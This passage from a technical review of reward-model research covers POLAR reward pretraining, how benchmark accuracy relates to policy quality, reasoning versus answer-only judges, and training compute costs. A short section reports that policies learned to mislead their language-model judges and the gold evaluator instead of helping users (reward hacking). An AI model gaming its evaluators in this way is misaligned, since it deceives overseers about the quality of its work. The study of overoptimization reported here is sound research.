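The references explain nearly all of the gains on STEM and creative writing. Pretraining added three correct answers in STEM and lost one in creative writing. It helped on chat, hurt on brainstorming, and made no difference overall. At 1.8 billion parameters, references raised the average from 63.3% to 72.6%, and pretraining raised it slightly further, to 74.0%.

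The top-ranked answer, used as the reference, gives a lot of information about what the judges liked, but only a model trained to use references can take full advantage of it. Adding the reference to Skywork-27B's prompt lowered its average from 72.4% to 70.6%, probably because its training included no such prompts. Testing each competitor both with and without the reference was reasonable, but POLAR still had the advantage of being trained to use one.

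It is also somewhat unclear whose preferences RMB measures. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was the main annotator and that people checked its work. GPT-4o and o1, later OpenAI models, wrote some of the answers used to fine-tune POLAR, so POLAR may have learned preferences similar to GPT-4's.

POLAR's results are not comparable with other published RMB scores either. *Think Twice* (2025) reports a score of 60.2 for Skywork-27B on this benchmark, about 12 points below the model's score in POLAR's version of the test. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 81.2 on RMB's pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. That is higher than POLAR-7B's 76.3, but the two scores come from different tests.

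### Reinforcement learning with POLAR

Dou and colleagues then used each reward model to train four policies with PPO on 1.25 million prompts. For every prompt, GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer. The table shows the policies' average scores on 20 benchmarks and the results of fine-tuning three of the policies directly on those answers.

| Policy | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | Skywork-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
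|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8 billion | 56.5 | 56.4 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 47.4 | not tested | 49.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Both POLAR models beat every competitor on every policy. The results are averages over several training runs, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain them.

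POLAR also avoided some of the damage reinforcement learning can do. POLAR-7B raised the average in all six benchmark groups (general tasks, instruction following, coding, reasoning, math and knowledge) for all four policies, while Skywork-27B lowered at least two of the six for every policy. The worst drop came with the smaller InternLM2 reward model, which cut the Llama policy's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 71.3 to 54.3. With POLAR-7B the score was 70.7. This may be the best argument for POLAR, because HumanEval scores programs by whether they pass its tests, so a judge's taste in style can't affect the result.

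Three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, account for between 47% and 62% of POLAR-7B's average gain, depending on the policy. On AlpacaEval, the Llama policy's score rose from 23.7 to 72.3. A language model judges the answers on all three, so if a policy learns to write like GPT-4o, its scores may rise more than its usefulness to people. Two other chat benchmarks hardly affect the average because the paper averages their ten-point scores with percentages.

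### Labels, references and pretraining

The same two simpler reward models show how much each part of POLAR contributed to the policy. Dou and colleagues ran this experiment only with the InternLM3 policy. The figures in brackets are the gains over the row above.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Conventional, POLAR's labels | 57.60 (+1.11) | 59.73 (+3.24) |
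| With references | 59.45 (+1.85) | 60.76 (+1.03) |
| With references and pretraining (POLAR) | 62.60 (+3.15) | 63.18 (+2.42) |

At 7 billion parameters, almost half of the total gain of 6.69 points came from training an ordinary reward model on POLAR's labels. References added 1.03 points and pretraining added 2.42, or 36% of the total. At 1.8 billion parameters, pretraining accounted for about half of the gain.

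The conventional model in this experiment also scored higher than Skywork-27B, 59.73 to 58.34, with about a quarter as many parameters. Some of POLAR's lead over its competitors therefore does not come from its method. One likely reason is the choice of prompts, since most of the prompts in POLAR's preference data and most of those used for reinforcement learning came from public sets such as UltraFeedback. WorldPM, the strongest competitor, had also been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

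Pretraining helped mainly with open-ended answers. At 7 billion parameters, about 85% of the gain from pretraining came from the general and instruction-following benchmarks. On the other 13 benchmarks, which test coding, reasoning, math and knowledge, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Open-ended tasks most need a reward model, so this is good news if the language-model judges are reliable. If the judges favor answers that resemble those of the models that wrote the references, some of the measured gain is not real. Human judgments of the same answers would help settle this.

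Another possible explanation is that POLAR's pretraining data included a great deal of text from close relatives of the policy it was scoring. The pool of models that generated this data included 78 checkpoints of InternLM3's base model, though not its chat model. Repeating the experiment with a policy from an unrelated family would show whether the benefit of pretraining depends on this overlap.

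The results are still evidence that reward pretraining can be a good use of compute. The policy trained with POLAR-1.8B scored 62.60, compared with 60.76 for the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model that had references but no reward pretraining. By the $6ND$ rule, POLAR-1.8B's ordinary pretraining and reward pretraining together took about 3.7 × 10²² operations, while ordinary pretraining of the larger model took 1.7 × 10²³, more than four times as much. Other language models also generated POLAR's training text, which would add roughly 2 × 10²² operations at the pool's average size of about 12 billion parameters. The total would still be about a third of the larger model's.

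For this policy, a small reward model with special training did better than a larger one without it. The advantage was again in chat and instruction following. On coding and reasoning, the larger model trained a slightly better policy.

### Learning from the references directly

Stronger models wrote the references, so POLAR's gains might have come only from imitating those models. To test this, Dou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the policies on the same prompts and references, without a reward model. The average score hardly changed for the two smaller policies and rose by 1.3 points for the largest. Reinforcement learning with POLAR-7B raised all three by about 6 to 7 points.

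The overall averages combine large gains and large losses on individual benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen policy's AlpacaEval score from 37.3 to 75.5, close to the 78.9 it reached with POLAR-7B, so imitation could explain most of the gain with POLAR. But on WildBench, fine-tuning cut the smaller Qwen policy's score from 24.3 to 2.8, while POLAR raised it to 40.3. Fine-tuning also lowered math scores for all three policies.

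One likely reason for the difference is that fine-tuning trains the policy to reproduce every word of answers it would not have written itself, including steps that may be beyond its ability, while reinforcement learning only makes some of the policy's own answers more likely.

The experiment shows that the references alone do not explain POLAR's results, at least when the policy learns from them by imitation. It does not show that POLAR is the best way to turn references into a reward, because Dou and colleagues did not train a policy with BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences, or any other simple measure of similarity. In other work, policies trained with BLEU have done about as well as those trained with a reward model.

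### Web text against 26 million labels

Fan and colleagues compared their reward models with two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Their own models were trained on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, without preference labels. In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers per prompt, the Skywork models did better in most settings, but the gap shrank as the policy writing the answers became more capable. The web-text model built on Qwen2.5 beat at least one Skywork model in several cases, on math problems and on a test of recognizing hateful statements.

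These comparisons use each reward model's best result at any N, so they don't penalize a reward model whose picks get worse as N grows. A capable policy also gets most of the easier problems right regardless of the reward model, which leaves less room for reward models to differ.

The table compares the same models as rewards for reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems. It also lists their scores on RewardBench 2. The control is the Qwen model with a random score head.

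| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score head, 7B | not reported | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web text, 7B | 57.0 | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 74.7 | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text model scored 27 points lower on RewardBench 2 than the larger Skywork model, yet the two were almost equally good at training the smaller policy on MATH. The smaller Skywork model did better than the larger one in three of the four columns.

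This is less impressive for web text than it looks, because the random head alone raised the smaller policy's MATH score from 26.8% to 39.9%. The best reward model, trained on 26 million labels, added only 4.0 points to that. Since a random reward produced about three quarters of the best model's gain, this experiment can hardly be used to distinguish good reward models from mediocre ones.

The differences on GSM8K are even smaller. Its test set has 1,319 problems, so the 0.7-point range for the larger policy amounts to about nine problems. Fan and colleagues also used each run's best test result over five rounds of training, which favors runs whose scores fluctuate more.

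The results suggest that a small amount of web text can produce a useful reward for math, though curated labels worked better on MATH for both policies. The comparison does not cover essays or advice.

### Why accuracy can mispredict training value

In these comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on preference tests did not predict the quality of the trained policy well. POLAR-7B was no more accurate than the same model without pretraining, but the policy trained with it scored 2.4 points higher. From POLAR-1.8B to POLAR-7B, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, while policy scores rose by anywhere from 0.6 points for two of the policies to 3.6 for Llama.

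Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely the two are related. They made ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then trained a policy with each reward model. By treating each reward model in turn as the true preference and the other nine as imperfect copies, they got 90 combinations to study. For each one, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved:

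$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the imperfect reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on the true reward. If training on the imperfect reward raises $J$ from 1 to 3, and training on the true reward would have raised it to 5, the share is one half.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. The relationship was much weaker for some tasks. On math prompts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

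Part of the problem is the choice of answers in the test. PPO improves the policy, so the reward model soon has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-N, comparisons between middling and poor answers were more informative. POLAR's test on RMB compares the second- and third-ranked answers, whatever their quality.

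A second problem is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a reward model ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the second provides a very weak training signal for the policy.

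Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least

$$t \ge \frac{c}{v^{1/3}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the KL penalty and properties of the policy. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. In the example, the minimum is about 12 times as long for the second reward model.

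If a reward model's scores are all too small, a developer can multiply them. It is harder to fix a reward model whose scores differ mainly between good answers and terrible ones that the policy never writes, because the answers the policy does write get similar scores. Such a model may do very well on a benchmark full of terrible answers and still give the policy little to learn from. Because policies write different answers, the best reward model for one may be a poor choice for another.

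For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking but moved the scores closer together. The table shows three of the five imperfect models and the two perfectly accurate rewards.

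| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first two rounds of training, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. After one round, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only five imperfect rewards and the squeezed one, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance.

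Accuracy mattered more as training continued. Policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. In another test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. A good reward model needs both variance and accuracy. An average of the two predicted improvement in the first round better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

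Reward variance could explain why pretraining improved POLAR's policies without improving its accuracy. A network that has learned to detect small differences between language models may also spread out the scores of answers from a single policy. Dou and colleagues did not measure this spread, but they could easily do so by scoring several answers per prompt with their existing reward models.

Wide gaps between scores help only if they reflect real differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which can lead to bad policies. It proposes grouping similar scores together so that the policy gets the same reward for answers the model can't reliably tell apart. POLAR, for example, scored two correct answers to the "strawberry" question about five points apart, depending on which resembled the reference.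 Its scores may therefore have a high variance partly because of differences other than quality.

### Better benchmarks and their limits

Newer benchmarks are designed to better predict how useful a reward model will be in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results in reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. In most categories the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

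One category tests for the oversensitivity just described. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should score all of them above any wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 81.2 in this category and the older 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM model scored 86.2, although the Skywork model had the higher overall score (84.1 to 76.5).

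Scores on RewardBench 2 correlate strongly with results in best-of-N sampling, but they predict PPO results less reliably. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model with a high benchmark score can still produce a much worse policy if it is built on a different family of language models from the policy. They recommend choosing a reward model from the policy's own family.

This does not seem to explain POLAR's lead, because POLAR-7B started from an InternLM model yet improved the Llama policy by 9.0 points and the InternLM policy by only 6.7. But it may have put Fan and colleagues' web-text model at a disadvantage, since that model came from the Qwen family, while both policies and both Skywork reward models came from the Llama family.

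A benchmark average can also hide weaknesses that a policy will exploit during reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict its usefulness in training better than its average does. The problem affects generative reward models as well as those that output a single score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that the more accurate generative models did not always provide the better training signal.

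### Missing comparisons

As of December 2026, more than a year after POLAR's release, only its developers appear to have published a test of it. One obstacle is that POLAR needs a reference answer, which standard benchmarks don't supply. Most RewardBench 2 questions, for instance, have only one good answer, and using it as the reference would give the solution away. A tester would have to get new references from another model, and the result would then depend partly on how good that model was.

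POLAR's developers also haven't compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-27B, which they did compare with POLAR, scores 75.8. That improvement came from better labels, without reward pretraining. POLAR's lead over older conventional models may therefore be larger than its lead over current ones.

A new comparison would be fairest in reinforcement learning, where every prompt can come with a reference. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) has a suitable design, with 100,000 open-ended prompts. Adding POLAR, with and without its pretraining, would compare it with rewards the paper already uses, including a strong conventional model (a Skywork-Reward-V2 model), a simple use of the same references (BLEU) and a reward that contains no information (random numbers).

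## Spending compute when the reward model scores

A developer can spend extra compute each time the reward model scores an answer, instead of on a larger training stage. A generative reward model can write out its reasons before it gives a verdict, or judge the same answers several times and combine the results. Both methods usually raise accuracy on fixed tests, but their effect on policies is less clear. In one 2026 experiment, policies trained with reward models that reasoned first were usually worse than policies trained with reward models that only gave a verdict. In another, the policies trained with reasoning reward models scored much higher, but the scores turned out to be misleading.

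### How DeepSeek-GRM scores an answer

DeepSeek-GRM, which the AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced in 2025, is a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2. Given a prompt and one or more answers, it works in three steps:

1. It writes principles for judging this particular prompt. For a request to explain a lease to a tenant, they might be legal accuracy, plain language and a clear list of deadlines.
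2. It writes a critique of each answer based on those principles.
3. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, which a program reads from the text.

Training had two stages. In the first, the developers sampled several critiques per prompt and fine-tuned the model on those whose scores agreed with the preference labels. They dropped prompts that the model always judged correctly, since these had nothing left to teach. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a critique earned +1 if it gave the preferred answer the highest score and −1 if it did not. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt:

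$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If three of four critiques are right, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right critique gets $A = 0.58$, which makes it more likely, and the wrong one gets −1.73, which makes it less likely. Nobody has to write example principles or critiques, because the preference labels alone determine the reward.

To use more compute, the developers sample up to 32 sets of principles and critiques and add up the scores. Suppose three critiques give answer A 7, 6 and 8 points and answer B 6, 8 and 6. A wins by 21 to 20. Adding scores also allows finer distinctions, since one critique has only 10 possible scores but 32 critiques have 289 possible totals. Some critiques are poor, so a second reward model estimates whether each critique's verdict is right, and only the critiques it rates highest count toward the total.

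The table gives the developers' average scores on four reward-model benchmarks.

| Reward model | Average |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques and the second model | 72.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, 340 billion parameters | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

Simply adding 32 critiques gained 1.1 points, and filtering them gained another 1.8. The second model therefore contributed more than the repeated sampling did.

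The developers also compared extra samples with extra parameters. On RewardBench, 32 critiques from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one critique from a 671-billion-parameter model. When used with the second model, the 27-billion-parameter model needed eight critiques to outperform the 671-billion-parameter one.

This saves memory but not computation. The larger model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. For critiques of equal length, 32 samples from the smaller model take about 23 times as many operations as one from the larger model, and eight samples take about six times as many. A developer who already has the larger model would do better to use it. The DeepSeek-GRM paper also measures only the reward model's accuracy as a judge and leaves its use in training policies to later work.

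### Reward models that reason at length

Later reward models reason without a fixed sequence of principles and critiques. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before giving a verdict, without example reasoning to copy. The model supplied the reward for training a policy on questions without known answers, which improved the policy's results on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. *RM-R1* (2025) varied a 14-billion-parameter reward model's output limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that long reasoning improved its average accuracy on three benchmarks. Training the model to reason also worked better than fine-tuning it on the verdicts alone.

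A reward model can reach the right verdict through unsound reasoning, because a choice between two answers is right about half the time even when the argument for it is worthless. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones and found that correct verdicts often came with flawed critiques. In math problems, where a lucky guess is far less likely, invalid reasoning almost never led to the correct answer.

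*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured how well reward models' reasons matched those of human judges. The match declined when training rewarded only correct verdicts. Rewarding matching reasons as well raised the measure from 25% to 37%. Bad reasons could matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, because a shortcut that works on the test answers may fail on the new kinds of answers a policy learns to write.

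### Turning verdicts into rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms need a number for each answer, but a generative reward model that compares two answers outputs a letter indicating the better one. The usual solution, as in GRAM, is to reward the new answer with the probability that it beats another answer from the policy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this wastes much of a reasoning model's knowledge. After writing out its reasoning, the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one answer, so a slightly better answer and a far better one may both get a reward of about 0.99.

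An alternative is to score each answer by how many other answers it beats. Those can be the policy's other answers to the same prompt or a fixed set of answers to it from a reference policy. With eight fixed answers, an answer that beats six scores three times as high as one that beats two.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained conventional and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs and used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The table shows the policy's results on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark and on MATH problems. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4 on AlpacaEval and 38.8 on MATH.

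| Reward | AlpacaEval, 3B reward model | MATH, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval, 8B reward model | MATH, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional score | 30.5 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| Probability, without reasoning | 32.4 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| Probability, after reasoning | 31.4 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Wins, after reasoning | 35.8 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins, with eight votes per comparison | 37.5 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 48.6 |

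Counting wins made a 3-billion-parameter reward model more useful than a conventional one with 8 billion. The gains on MATH suggest that the improvement wasn't limited to higher scores from the AlpacaEval judge. But these results don't show that reasoning helped. Reasoning made no consistent difference when the reward was a probability, and the comparison doesn't include a reward model that counts wins without reasoning, so the improvement could come entirely from comparing each answer with several others.

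Voting took a lot of compute to improve the smaller reward model. Eight votes raised its policy's AlpacaEval score by 1.7 points and its MATH score by 2.0. Switching to the larger reward model without voting raised them by 3.6 and 1.4, with about a third of the compute that voting used. If each of eight new answers is compared with eight fixed answers, with eight votes per comparison, the reward model has to write 512 verdicts per prompt, while a conventional reward model produces eight scores.

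### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges in creative writing

Raychev and colleagues avoided having to convert verdicts into numbers by training policies with online DPO, which only needs to know which of two answers is better. They compared two kinds of generative reward model, or judge, on creative writing. An answer-only judge outputs just "A" or "B", while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

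Their gold evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using votes to decide which story in each pair was better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The gold evaluator then labeled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote two stories for each prompt. A judge compared the stories in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the two verdicts canceled out.

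At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on human-written stories more often than answer-only judges did. Majority votes over 5 or 16 verdicts gave modest further gains, so the team used a single verdict per order in policy training to save compute.

The ranking usually reversed when the judges trained policies. The team rated policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means the gold evaluator is expected to prefer the higher-rated policy's stories about 64% of the time. The table compares the best point of each run, and a positive lead favors the answer-only judge.

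| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo points (95% interval) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

The answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval for its lead excludes zero. The intervals understate the uncertainty because they account only for which comparisons were in the data, and a second training run with the same judge might give a different lead.

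Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. In a separate comparison, which used a reasoning judge and a policy with 4 billion parameters each, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold evaluator would therefore prefer stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. The judge's reasoning did not prevent the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with conventional reward models.

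Training a reasoning judge for longer could make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of a 4-billion-parameter judge during its training and used each to train a policy. The copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%, so developers who choose the most accurate copy may not get the best policy.

### Judges larger than the policy

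Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With a 231-point gap, the gold evaluator should prefer stories from the policy trained with the largest judge over those from the policy trained with the smallest about 79% of the time.

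Increasing size helped reasoning judges less consistently. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 1,507, slightly better than the 1,451 peak with the 14-billion-parameter one. Both were below the 1,549 reached with the 8-billion-parameter answer-only judge, which also used much less compute per verdict. In this experiment, adding parameters to the judge was clearly a better use of compute than having it reason.

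Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the results from all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type. For answer-only judges, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 points in the average of a run's five best ratings, and each doubling of policy size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six fitted parameters for only 16 results, so it summarizes this experiment but is not a reliable scaling law.

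In individual results, the best way to divide parameters between policy and judge can also depend on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, the five best ratings averaged 1,645 for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1,513 for the reverse. With reasoning judges, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, by 1,488 to 1,402.

### Why the result may not be about reasoning

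The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct letter for each pair, while the reasoning judges were trained by GRPO, which rewards the model for reaching that letter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training algorithm.

Like the judges that won, the gold evaluator is a learned model from the Qwen3 family that was trained by supervised fine-tuning and answers without reasoning. An answer-only judge may therefore share more of its quirks than a reasoning judge. The researchers have tested the evaluator's agreement with Reddit votes only on stories that people wrote, not on those that policies write late in training.

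Some of those stories suggest that a high gold rating is an unreliable sign of good writing. At the peak of the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. A human reader would notice this after a few stories, but an evaluator that sees one pair at a time can't.

A small follow-up that used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge did not settle the question. The new judge preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The answer-only policy won 17 of the 40 comparisons between policies trained with 4-billion-parameter judges, and 25 of the 40 between those trained with 14-billion-parameter judges. The new judge also answered without reasoning, so even a clear win would not have ruled out a bias toward answer-only judges.

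### The opposite result with a reasoning gold evaluator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general chat prompts. Their gold evaluator, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They trained the main reasoning judges first to reproduce the gold evaluator's written reasoning and then with GRPO. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator, where 100 is perfect, and the gold evaluator's ratings of the resulting policies late in training.

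| Judge | Agreement | Gold rating of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | low |
| Answer-only with the gold evaluator's grading criteria, 14B | 89.7 | low |
| Reasoning, GRPO only, 8B | 86.0 | low |
| Reasoning, copied reasoning then GRPO, 4B | 85.9 | high |
| Reasoning, copied reasoning then GRPO, 8B | 89.3 | high |

Agreement again did not predict the result. The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement in the table, but the gold evaluator gave high ratings to the policies trained with it. Larger answer-only judges delayed overoptimization and gave higher peaks, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

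Longer reasoning improved the judges. Those that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens had agreement scores of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, and the policies trained with the 982-token judge had the highest gold ratings.

But when the researchers read the highly rated answers, they found that the policies had learned to mislead language-model judges instead of helping the user. The policies' answers also misled GPT-4.1, which judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. A policy built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6 there, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2. The policy had overoptimized the gold evaluator as well as the judge that trained it, and only reading the answers revealed this.

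This experiment helps explain the results in creative writing. Raychev and colleagues used reasoning judges trained by GRPO without copying the gold evaluator's reasoning, because their gold evaluator wrote none. The same method also failed for Liu, Yu and colleagues. In both experiments, the winning judges were the ones that judged most like the gold evaluator. The results may therefore mainly show that a judge should resemble whatever evaluates the policy, and they don't settle whether a judge's reasoning leads to answers that people prefer.

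### Replacing reward pretraining or adding to it

Spending compute at scoring time does not fully replace training. Raychev and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already reasoned before answering, but before it was trained as a judge, it agreed with the gold evaluator only 60.0% of the time. Training on the evaluator's labels raised agreement to 83.2%. Liu, Yu and colleagues also found that an untrained reasoning judge improved policies very little. But both teams used modest amounts of labeled data, so a reasoning judge may not need a large pretraining stage of its own.

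Reward pretraining also happens only once, whereas a reasoning judge uses compute in every policy training run. A reward model that will train hundreds of policies therefore justifies more pretraining than one that will train a few. Dou and colleagues report that POLAR-7B's reward pretraining used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run a reasoning judge while a policy trained for about 120 hours, or roughly 3,800 GPU-hours. The pretraining took as many GPU-hours as judging for about 40 such policies, and on faster GPUs. Judges that compare answers in pairs use more compute, and with one of these the same training took about six times as long.

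A reward model could, in principle, combine large-scale pretraining with written reasoning. GRAM-R2 already trains on unlabeled answers and writes explanations, although at a far smaller scale than POLAR. POLAR's developers hope to add reasoning, but one obstacle is that its pretraining does nothing to preserve the network's ability to write. Mixing in ordinary language modeling, as Askell and colleagues did when pretraining on forum votes, might preserve it. Using several references per prompt would be a simpler way to use more compute per score, since the reward model would not have to write anything.

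## Where a training budget should go

Reward pretraining for POLAR-7B took about as much compute as the ordinary pretraining before it, and generating its training text probably took at least half that amount in addition. That is a lot for a reward model but little compared with the compute used to train a leading language model. Whether reward pretraining is worth this compute depends largely on how much of a policy's training relies on a reward model. For recent open models, developers use verifiers for much of that training, and where they still use a reward model, they usually make it from an ordinary language model.

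### The bill for POLAR-7B

Dou and colleagues used about 160,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s for the reward pretraining. It took 1.5 × 10²³ operations by the $6ND$ rule, compared with 1.7 × 10²³ for the ordinary pretraining before it. Each GPU performed about 260 trillion operations per second, roughly a quarter of the chip's advertised maximum.

The estimate for reward pretraining may be low. The 3.6 trillion tokens seem to be the text the language models generated, but the reward model processes each reference twice, once with each candidate. If the three continuations in an example are equally long, it processes at least a third more tokens than the language models generated. That would bring the total to 2.0 × 10²³ operations, more than the ordinary pretraining.

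Dou and colleagues don't report what generating the text cost or how often they used each model. The 53 finished base models average 18 billion parameters, and the 78 checkpoints have 8 billion each. If the team used all of these equally often, the average size was 12 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, the cost was

$$2 \times (12\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{12}) \approx 0.9\times10^{23}$$

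If the finished models had generated all the text, the figure would have been 1.3 × 10²³. The number of GPU-hours is probably higher than these figures suggest, because GPUs are less efficient at generating text one token at a time than at training.

The table shows the cost of each stage at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The row for generating text assumes the same number of operations per second as in training.

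| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text | 91,000 or more | $180,000 or more |
| Reward pretraining, POLAR-7B | 160,000 | $320,000 |
| One round of fine-tuning on ranked answers | 8 | $16 |
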